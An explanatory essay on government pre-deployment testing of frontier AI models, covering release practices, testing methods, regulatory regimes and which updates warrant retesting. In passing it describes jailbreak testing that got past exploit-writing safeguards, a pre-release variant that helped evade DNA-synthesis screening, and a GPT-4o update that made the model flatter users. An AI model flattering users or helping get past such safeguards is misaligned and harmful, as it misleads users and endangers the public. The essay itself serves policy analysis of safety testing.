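# Why testing AI models before release fits awkwardly with how software is built and released

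## How AI models ship and how governments test them

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, governments have examined the capabilities and safeguards of some of these models, or had others do so on their behalf, before developers make them available. This is usually called pre-deployment testing. The bodies mainly responsible for it are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The European Union, California, New York and China have passed laws that also concern the release of models, with quite different requirements.

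Other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, have long tested products before release. A drug company settles on a formula, a regulator examines it, and patients later take that same formula. AI companies work more like software companies. They give early versions to small groups, keep changing the product after launch, and sell several variants of one model at once. A government that wants to test a model before release therefore has to decide which version to test and which event counts as the release.

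### From training run to general release

A model starts as a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model handles text, code or images well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Engineers save copies, called checkpoints, during training and use them as starting points for later work. That work includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Near launch, the developer has a family of related versions and picks one to ship.

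The developer builds safeguards around that version to limit misuse. Some are in the weights, because the model is trained to refuse certain requests, while others are separate programs and rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model of September 2026, lists several layers of safeguards. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology or cyber-attacks. A slower model then reads the flagged conversations and blocks answers above a set level of risk. Other monitors check whether the model is exceeding its user's instructions, and staff can restrict or ban accounts.

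A company's own employees usually use a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use inside the company that made it) and external deployment. Astra is a fairly well-documented example. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before staff could use Astra, it had to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company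 as a coding agent. The general release was on 3 September, sixteen days after the disclosure.

Many launches also include a limited preview, in which selected customers get the model early or with fewer restrictions. Astra has a standing arrangement of this kind, so two customers using it on the same day can get very different behavior. Security professionals who pass OpenAI's checks can use a setting called Daybreak Blue, in which the model refuses less. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a security flaw, under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

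A model can also change after launch. Most frontier models are hosted models, which run on the servers of the developer or a partner, so the company can change or withdraw them for every user at once. An update can change the model's weights, its standing instructions, the tools it may use, the filters around it, or the amount of computing it may use for an answer. Users often see only the model's name, which stays the same. OpenAI's system card cautions that, in its comparisons of Astra with earlier models, the figures for those models "may reflect later versions" and may differ from the values published at launch.

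In continuous delivery, a software team keeps its product ready to release at any time and ships small changes often, with automated tests to catch faults. A staged release gives access to successively larger groups, and the team can stop between steps. A rollback returns users to an earlier version after a fault turns up. For an AI model, stopping between steps and rolling back work only while the developer controls the running copy. A developer gives up that control when it publishes an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run or modify the weights, and nobody can recall them.

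OpenAI's releases from June to November 2026 show how quickly models can ship. On 26 June the company confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would at first go only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, a step it took under pressure from the Trump administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, followed on 22 September by two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later OpenAI released "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computer and browser. The same day, Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) reported that the company had pulled the release of another model, GPT-6.1. The safety page of OpenAI's newsroom lists GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, when GPT-6.2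 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol went on sale. In the 75 days from 3 September to 17 November, OpenAI released six models and one product built on a model it had already released.

OpenAI covered Sol, Luna and dots in appendices to the Astra system card instead of writing new cards. According to the card's change log, the company also corrected Astra's health scores because staff had misconfigured the original evaluation. It reran some alignment tests for dots with longer time budgets, because an agent that works unattended for long stretches raises questions that a chat session does not.

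Anthropic's models branch in a different way. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, explained in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5, then on the market, is the publicly accessible version of another model, Claude Mythos 5.

### What a test consists of

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. The lowest is the ordinary product with every safeguard on. Testers who want to know what the model could help a malicious user do need more access, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. Evaluators from other parts of the government may join in, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

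Testers then give the model tasks. Some are exam questions with known answers, and others are practical jobs that the model carries out over many steps with software tools. For example, UK AISI tests whether a model can mount novel attacks on a simulated corporate network with strong defences. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests on this network, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed all of them, which helps show that the other models did well because they were capable and not because the tests were easy.

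A score also depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the capability, which evaluators call elicitation. Testers can write better instructions, supply tools, allow repeated attempts and let the model use more computing on each attempt. A tester who stops early will underestimate what a patient attacker could get the model to do. Elicitation can even change which model looks stronger. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on finding flaws in JavaScript engines, the part of a web browser that runs a page's code. The two scored about the same when they produced similar amounts of output. With room to produce more, the older model reached 79.1%, while the newer one's best score was 66.3%.

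Testing the safeguards is a separate exercise. The tester leaves them on and tries to get past them, usually with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it should refuse. Access matters a good deal here too. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards before launch through a special interface that showed them which layer had blocked an attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated attackers, which could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company then took measures against those jailbreaks. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's attackers also had an enormous computing budget. Still, it suggests that a clean result from outside testers depends as much on what they could see as on the safeguards.

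The tester finishes by writing a report. Governments publish little of this, so the clearest view of a whole pre-release test comes from SecureBio, a private evaluator that studies the risk that AI will help people misuse biology. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the evaluators got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. They received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November. The model went on sale on 17 November, and a public summary followed on 2 December.

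SecureBio had access to several variants: one with the separate biology classifiers switched off, a "railfree" one with no biological safeguards, and others with all the safeguards customers would encounter. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the variant without classifiers scored about 61%, excluding questions it refused, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. Another SecureBio task asks a model to help evade the screening that DNA synthesis firms use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The results of this task were more consequential, because the first GPT-6.2 variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models with the classifiers off had refused all of them.

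OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary customers would probably have been blocked either way. But a jailbreak can get past a classifier, and a developer may switch the classifier off for trusted users, which leaves only the model's own refusals. The test found a weakness while there was still time to fix it, as supporters of such testing hope it will. Testing and building also went on side by side, with the product changing between the interim findings and the final report.

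### Voluntary access, duties to report, and approval

Government regimes differ most in what happens if a developer releases a model without the government's agreement. Under voluntary access, there is no legal penalty, because the developer had no obligation to let the testers in. Under a duty to test and report, the developer must evaluate its model and tell the authorities or the public what it found, but it can release the model without waiting for a response. An approval regime forbids release until an authority agrees. People on both sides of the debate tend to call all three "government testing", which causes much confusion.

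CAISI tests models under agreements with five developers. NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that their agreements promised the government access to major new models before and after public release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The research service also points out that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover every frontier company.

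President Trump added a second American channel, limited to cyber capabilities, on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmarking process and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray told its clients that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, because the criteria are secret. Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get it early.

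Under the order, developers may give the government access to a new model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to give it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does. Section 3(b) sets no minimum period and no date for public release. News reports often get this timing wrong. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes companies sharing previews of new models with the government before the models "are released to the public". An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong forum essay that quotes the final wording correctly and calls 90 days "more than an entire product cycle".

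Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. On paper, then, the order is a voluntary-access arrangement. However, the disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises and does not limit the government's other powers. The administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

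Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders know its terms largely from press reports. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and that it explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the group that saw the framework in advance included few open-source developers.

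UK AISI, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also depends on developers' consent and cannot delay a launch. But it had access to Astra before the public did, as the launch-day version of the model's system card shows. The card has sections on the institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show compliance. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model by the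 time it goes on the market, and must keep the report current. OpenAI has committed to reconsidering its own report at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The provider needs no permit to launch, but the Commission can later demand access to the model to test it. It can also ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine a provider that doesn't comply with that request.

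California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, relies more on disclosure than on testing by the state. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold most of the expertise, and it gives public bodies the means to check what the companies claim. New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and Illinois has a comparable framework. One document can serve several of these regimes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet both the California law and the European code, and it allows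 for risk assessment during development and after deployment as well as before launch.

China comes closest to an approval regime. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice, companies complete the filing before they launch. The assessment focuses heavily on a model's output, including on politics, so it overlaps only partly with the tests of cyber and biological capability that CAISI and UK AISI focus on. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida that opposes vetting models in advance, calls this a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce. It fears that American vetting could become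 the same, because an official who can hold up a company's revenue can make demands that go well beyond safety.

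## The software argument and the case for testing first

The James Madison Institute worries about what officials might do with a veto. A different objection would stand even if every official behaved perfectly. AI is software, on this view, and a test designed for products that stay the same suits software badly. Critics usually put forward only the parts of the argument that fit the proposal in front of them. Assembled, it has five premises:

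1. Models change too often for anyone to test every version. A test result may therefore describe a product that customers no longer use.
2. Government review is slow or unpredictable beside the weeks or months between releases.
3. A model has no single moment of deployment. Staff use it, then selected customers, then everyone, and a law has to attach the test to one of these steps.
4. Many faults appear only when large numbers of people use a model, and the developer can then repair them quickly.
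5. An openly published model has no release that a regulator can control, because copies spread beyond the reach of the developer and of any one government.

The conclusion is that a required test costs much and catches little.

Constant change (premise 1) and staggered deployment (premise 3) force a regulator to choose between testing every version at every stage, which multiplies the burden, and testing once, which leaves most of what people use untested. Slow review (premise 2) affects only the burden of testing, while faults that surface in use (premise 4) and uncontrolled copies (premise 5) limit how much testing can achieve.

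Even if all five premises are true, though, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A required test is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of testing plus the benefits lost while the model waits. That expected harm is the chance that the model has a dangerous fault, multiplied by the chance that the test finds it in time and by the damage it would otherwise have done. The premises mostly concern the chance that the test finds the fault, the cost of testing, and the benefits lost to delay. Only the claim about quick repair concerns the damage. If the damage could be large enough, a test that rarely finds anything might still be worth requiring, and much of the disagreement is about whether the damage could be that large.

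### What the critics rely on

Much of the 2026 debate goes back to a remark by Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council. On 6 May he described a possible executive order under which AI models that could create security weaknesses would reach the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines may be sold in the United States.

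Taken literally, Hassett's comparison described an approval regime. The draft order that leaked later that month was much weaker. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the draft, like the order President Trump eventually signed, was voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. On 21 May Trump postponed signing even this weaker draft, saying it "could have been a blocker". The critics who wrote in May were therefore responding more to Hassett's comparison than to any text the government was about to adopt.

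Daniel Lyons replied two days after Hassett spoke, in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026). He writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. Lyons argues that researchers can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed. By contrast, a language model's output depends on billions of parameters and a nearly infinite range of inputs, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone estimate how likely it is. Even developers with full access to their own models cannot eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. He concludes that a government certificate would give "at most a false sense of security".

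Lyons relies here on premise 4, that faults appear in use, rather than the similar-sounding premise about constant change. A model that nobody altered after launch would pose the same problem. His remedy follows from premise 4. Companies would police themselves, courts would make them pay for harms that do occur, and industry standards would develop from those court cases.

His reasoning is stronger against promising that a model is safe than against searching for particular dangers. A tester would have to rule out every harmful use to certify a model as safe, but can show that it is able to break into well-defended computers just by seeing it do so. Lyons points to Anthropic, whose in-house tests showed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to a small coalition of companies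 so that they could improve their defences. Lyons concludes that no government mandate was necessary, but the case also shows that testing before release can catch something important.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, also responds to Hassett and focuses mainly on delay. The FDA first approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials for harm from approved drugs but rarely for the deaths of patients waiting for approval, so officials err on the side of caution. The essay argues that delaying an AI model could do more damage than delaying a drug because it could slow progress across the whole economy.

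The essay then compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that AI models often last. The comparison is uneven because the drug figure runs from discovery to registration and includes years of laboratory work and trials. The FDA's final review takes six to ten months, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that proposes an approval regime for frontier models. Drug approval would still fit AI poorly at that speed, since even a six-month review would use up 40 to 60 percent of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. The premise about slow review holds if an AI regulator works at the FDA's pace, but it wouldn't have to, and SecureBio's whole test of GPT-6.2 Astra took eighteen days.

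A separate complaint is that government review is unpredictable. A company can plan around a long review if it knows the length and the rules. Londoño (2026) makes this complaint in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. By July, the government had pressed OpenAI over GPT-5.6 and used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable, which led Anthropic to shut the model down for weeks. Nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. According to Londoño, Anthropic said it had tested its model with officials and received assurances that it was safe, yet the government later justified the controls with verbal evidence.

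Londoño calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" but thinks the informal process is worse, because a reviewer acting under a statute has to give public reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass such a statute and limit it to significant risks, whereas Lyons would leave the matter to companies and courts. Londoño's support for a statute is somewhat in tension with his own complaint that the FDA, which already works under one, has imposed extra reviews for political reasons.

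| Premise | Lyons | Londoño | Out of Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Constant change | In passing | In passing | Partly: models last 10 to 15 months |
| 2. Slow or unpredictable review | No: the cost he stresses is compliance | Central: unpredictability | Central: delay |
| 3. No single moment of deployment | No | No | No |
| 4. Faults appear in use; repair is quick | Central, mainly the first half | No | Partly: favours rapid response to threats |
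| 5. Open models escape control | No | No | No |

None of the three uses the premise about the moment of deployment, but people who take approval seriously do raise it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's powers over a drug begin when a company markets it, and asks what the equivalent event would be for AI. The first of five major challenges listed in *Certified Safe* is that a company might quietly use an unapproved model internally.

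The three critics also don't argue that open models escape control. The newsletter essay raises the concern that approval would crush open-source developers, which assumes that a regulator can reach them. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, came closer to that argument in May, when he said that Chinese models and others would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months whatever American laboratories did. Görgen reports that Sacks wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies unconstrained.

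Some of the critics' other objections have nothing to do with software. Lyons and the newsletter essay both argue that compliance costs protect large incumbents from startups, and Londoño argues that review invites political favouritism. These two objections would apply equally to a drug regulator. The essay also objects on free-speech grounds.

### The case for testing first

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, argued for an approval requirement in a podcast interview on 6 October 2026. He said that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hinton guessed that only a year or two might remain before the situation becomes much worse, but he stressed that this was speculation.

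Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account, describes Hinton's aim as moving the burden of proof from society to the developer. He wasn't asking companies to stop developing AI. At present, an outsider who suspects a model is dangerous usually has to show it after launch, whereas an approval process would require the company to show beforehand that the danger is acceptable. Hinton had recently heard the idea at a closed briefing with US senators. His billion-dollar figure also supports his opponents' case, because Lyons expects a bill of that size to keep newcomers out.

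The most important reason for testing first is that some harms cannot be undone. *Certified Safe* opens with a liquid medicine for strep throat that an American company sold in 1937. The company's laboratory had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, and they recovered the 234 gallons that remained, but more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

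For AI, the closest parallels are a model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen and a set of weights that a foreign state steals. A developer can withdraw a model in minutes, but it cannot take back what a user has learned or stop a thief from running a copy. This is a good answer to the claim that quick repair makes testing unnecessary, though it applies only to severe harms. The parallel with the poisoned medicine is also imperfect, because chemists knew what to look for and a simple toxicity test would have caught the fault, while testers have no comparable short list of things to check in a general-purpose model.

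The risks of releasing a model also fall on the whole population while the companies collect most of the benefits, as *Certified Safe* puts it. Competition then rewards a company that cuts testing short to launch first. Lyons would rely on lawsuits to address this. He has a point about ordinary harms, since they will have identifiable victims and each case will teach the industry something. But the AI Now Institute warns that it is hard to prove an AI system caused a harm, and that rich companies can treat fines as a routine expense. A court also cannot collect more than a company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter companies from risking the largest disasters.

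A third reason is that intelligence agencies have secret information about hostile states and weapons programmes that private testers usually cannot see. Görgen reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for these agencies not to get early access to advanced models.

Görgen, a Brazilian government policy specialist, thinks testing by intelligence agencies has little in common with FDA review. The FDA publishes its evaluations and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas an intelligence agency keeps its results secret and works to protect one country, not a model's users elsewhere. Secret testing can still improve a model if the agency tells the developer what it found, but it cannot reassure the public or help other companies avoid the same mistake. Classified knowledge is therefore a good reason to let the government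 examine models but a weaker reason to let it block them, because outsiders could not check whether a refusal was justified.

A required test can also produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the AI Now study, has observed that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The AI Now Institute thinks a regulator may have the most leverage before a product is approved for sale, because the company badly wants something that only the regulator can give. The FDA has considerably less power once a drug is on the market.

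*Certified Safe* describes how this might work for AI, using a procedure based mainly on how new aircraft designs are certified. The regulator first authorises the training run. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. The developer later performs the experiments and the regulator verifies them. If the model meets the requirements, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions for release and the monitoring required afterwards. A company that wanted to launch would have a strong reason to make good experiments possible.

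Writing the list is the hard part. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that AI's novel risks make it difficult to know when a list is complete, citing *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell. The AI Now Institute goes further. It thinks FDA-style review suits an application with a definite use much better than the base model underneath, where identifying the possible harms in advance may be an intractable problem. This is surprisingly close to Lyons's view, but Lyons would leave companies to test for themselves. Although the institute neither endorses nor rejects a new agency for AI, it would at least require companies to document their base models.

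The FDA also checks whether a drug works, and the AI Now Institute wants AI companies to provide evidence of benefits as well as risks. This partly meets the demand in the newsletter essay that any safety review count the good a delayed model would have done. Regulators could weigh benefits against risks only if someone had measured the benefits, and the institute thinks clear evidence of them is lacking.

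Finally, supporters argue that a government would need to cover only a few models. *Certified Safe* suggests a threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. In 2024, no model had crossed it. A threshold that high would also exempt university laboratories and most startups, which addresses much of the complaint that required testing favors incumbents.

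But the number of covered models may not stay small. Training costs keep rising, so more models will cross any fixed threshold. Better methods also let smaller models match older, larger ones, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. In one example from *Certified Safe*, a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. The number also depends on what a regulator treats as a new model. At OpenAI's pace in the autumn of 2026, one company would release nearly thirty models a year. Some of those releases were cheaper versions of the main model, so a regulator that reviewed each family once would have far fewer reviews to do.

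### Opposing any test and opposing approval

Objections to testing and objections to approval often appear together, but they need different premises. Someone who opposes all government testing before release, even voluntary testing, has to show that a test reveals little even when it doesn't delay the release. Two of the premises could establish that, but only in strong forms: that updates change models so much that a result soon provides no information about the current version, or that the dangerous faults stay hidden until the public starts using the model. The premise that review is slow doesn't support this objection, because a developer in a voluntary scheme can launch without waiting. The premise about open models doesn't support it either, since a developer can give testers access before publishing the weights.

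None of the three critics goes this far. Lyons praises Anthropic's in-house testing, the newsletter essay supports voluntary testing by government, and Londoño wants a clearer legal process.

The case against requiring approval is easier to make than the case against testing, because a test might work well and still be a poor basis for a veto. It depends heavily on whether review is slow or unpredictable, and on whether deployment happens at a clear moment, since the law must name the act that requires permission. It also relies on a weaker form of the premise about constant change, because even a useful test can become a bottleneck if updates must be reviewed again. The premise about open models would show that approval burdens some developers while others escape it. Finally, repair has to be fast enough that holding a model back would prevent little of the harm in question. This last premise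 is the opponents' weakest, because the case for approval concerns harms that no repair can address.

The supporters' reasons also apply to different policies. Classified knowledge and the need for evidence justify giving the government access to models, and perhaps making tests compulsory. Irreversible harm and the developers' skewed incentives are the better arguments for a veto.

Many people who want compulsory testing do not ask that developers get permission before each release. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking the Senate for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them. A law could require all of this without making companies get a licence for each model.

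In practice, however, testing a product is hard to separate from the power to block it. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to order recalls effectively controls releases too, because a company gains little by launching a product that officials will immediately withdraw. Londoño reaches much the same conclusion from the opposite side, calling the White House's voluntary process a licensing system in disguise.

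### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

A bill before Congress falls between voluntary testing and approval. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The programme would offer classified tests, including attempts to defeat safeguards using attacks at least as sophisticated as those expected in the real world, and would give each developer a formal report.

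Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day. But the bill contains no pass mark. A developer that had taken part and supplied the material could release its model before the results came in, or after the model had done badly. The bill is therefore stricter than the voluntary agreements with CAISI, but it does not make release depend on approval.

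The software argument applies to some parts of the bill more than others. The bill makes clear when deployment happens by defining it as giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, so the ban doesn't cover a company's internal use. The definition expressly includes open-source release, which gives officials a chance to examine the weights before they spread, at least when the developer is within reach of American law. But the bill has no rule on which updates need a new test, and no deadline for the department to finish one. Slow review would matter less than under an approval regime, because developers don't have to wait for a decision, but repeated requests for material could still delay a launch.

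Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a personal blog, called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly develop into active regulation, and noted that it provides no new money. The bill's text gives that prediction some support. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, and the programme would develop options as drastic as nationalisation to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence. But the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

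Hawley presents the bill more modestly. He told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that the administration already does some of this testing informally, and that he wants more process around it so that it continues. Londoño wants rules for much the same reason. According to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026 after a series of incidents involving AI agents, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said instead that companies could regulate themselves.

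Another group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating a bill closer to an approval system. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike under the FDA's rules, companies could launch under this bill unless officials objected, so only disputed models would face a formal delay. Cautious companies might still wait for an informal sign that officials would not object. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

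## Which changes make a model new enough to test again

Any mandatory test needs a rule on which updates require a new one, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't have such a rule. If the rule is too loose, a developer can submit a cautious version of its model and sell a less cautious one a month later, but if it is too strict, the model must be tested again whenever the developer rewords an instruction. Critics who stress that models change constantly doubt that any rule can avoid both problems.

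A test result applies to one set of weights running with particular instructions, tools, filters and computing power. Which of these must stay the same for the result to hold depends on what the test measured. Suppose testers switch off a model's filters and find that it still cannot plan a serious cyber-attack. Later changes to the filters don't affect that finding, but a new tool or more computing power might overturn it. Changes to the filters do matter when the test is of safeguards. If testers fail to get past a filter in March and the developer loosens it in April, the March result is a poor guide to the product on sale, even though the weights are identical.

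Test results also become outdated when the model stays the same, because users keep finding better prompts and building better software around it. OpenAI allows for this in its governance framework by treating the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what it can do.

### Four hard cases

A developer can put new weights behind an old name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so developers who built products on that name got a succession of different models. Some names are meant to switch models. According to Google's documentation, one kind of Gemini name always points to the latest stable model. Customers get improvements without changing their code, but test results have to be tied to a dated version because the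 model behind the name can change. New weights also deserve the most suspicion because retraining can alter behavior that nobody meant to change. In 2025, for example, OpenAI had to roll back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

A model's tools, safeguards and computing budget can also change while its weights stay the same. A model that could only write text may get a web browser and a place to run code. Under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue setting, Astra completes most exploit requests instead of very few, which gives an idea of how much a change in safeguards can matter. The computing budget matters too, since GPT-5.6 Sol pulled well ahead of its successor on browser flaws once both were allowed to write more.

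Many of these changes happen outside the company that made the model. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) covers businesses that build a language model into a product such as a clinical research platform. The supplier may release a new version, an engineer may edit the prompt template, or someone may update the reference documents the model uses. Any of these can change the answers without a visible change in the product's code. Zhou wants such businesses to rerun the same questions regularly and watch for differences, because passing at launch proves little about later behavior.

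It is less obvious whether a compressed copy of a model needs testing again. A company can make a model cheaper to run by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantization. When Abraham and Bucknall looked at hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Together AI disclosed that it used a compact format called MXFP4, while Groq did not disclose what precision it used. Rounding the weights will usually make a model somewhat less capable, so a finding that the original couldn't do something dangerous will probably hold for the copy. It is harder to be confident that the copy will still refuse what the original refused, because refusals also depend on the rounded weights. A tester would have to rerun the safeguards test to find out.

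Finally, a provider can route a request to a different model without telling the user, perhaps because the question looks easy and a cheaper model will do. None of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* disclosed the route in its responses. A test can still be valid if the testers examined every model that might receive a request. But if they examined only the strongest one, they may have missed a weaker model that refuses less often. Adding a model to the route should therefore count as a change, even if the existing models stay the same.

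### What outsiders can check

Abraham and Bucknall call a change "silent" if it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't disclose it with a named version and a date. Their scorecard covers nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, such as Amazon Bedrock, that run models from several developers. It has 29 questions for the nine providers, worth up to 37 points, and four more questions for the hosts. One researcher scored the public documents and what an ordinary customer could see through each provider's programming interface (API). The other then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

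The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI had the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The averages are less informative than the pattern in the answers:

| What the public can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general name points to | 2 |
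| The exact version that underwent the safety tests | 1, in part |
| A way to match the model now running to its published tests | 0 |

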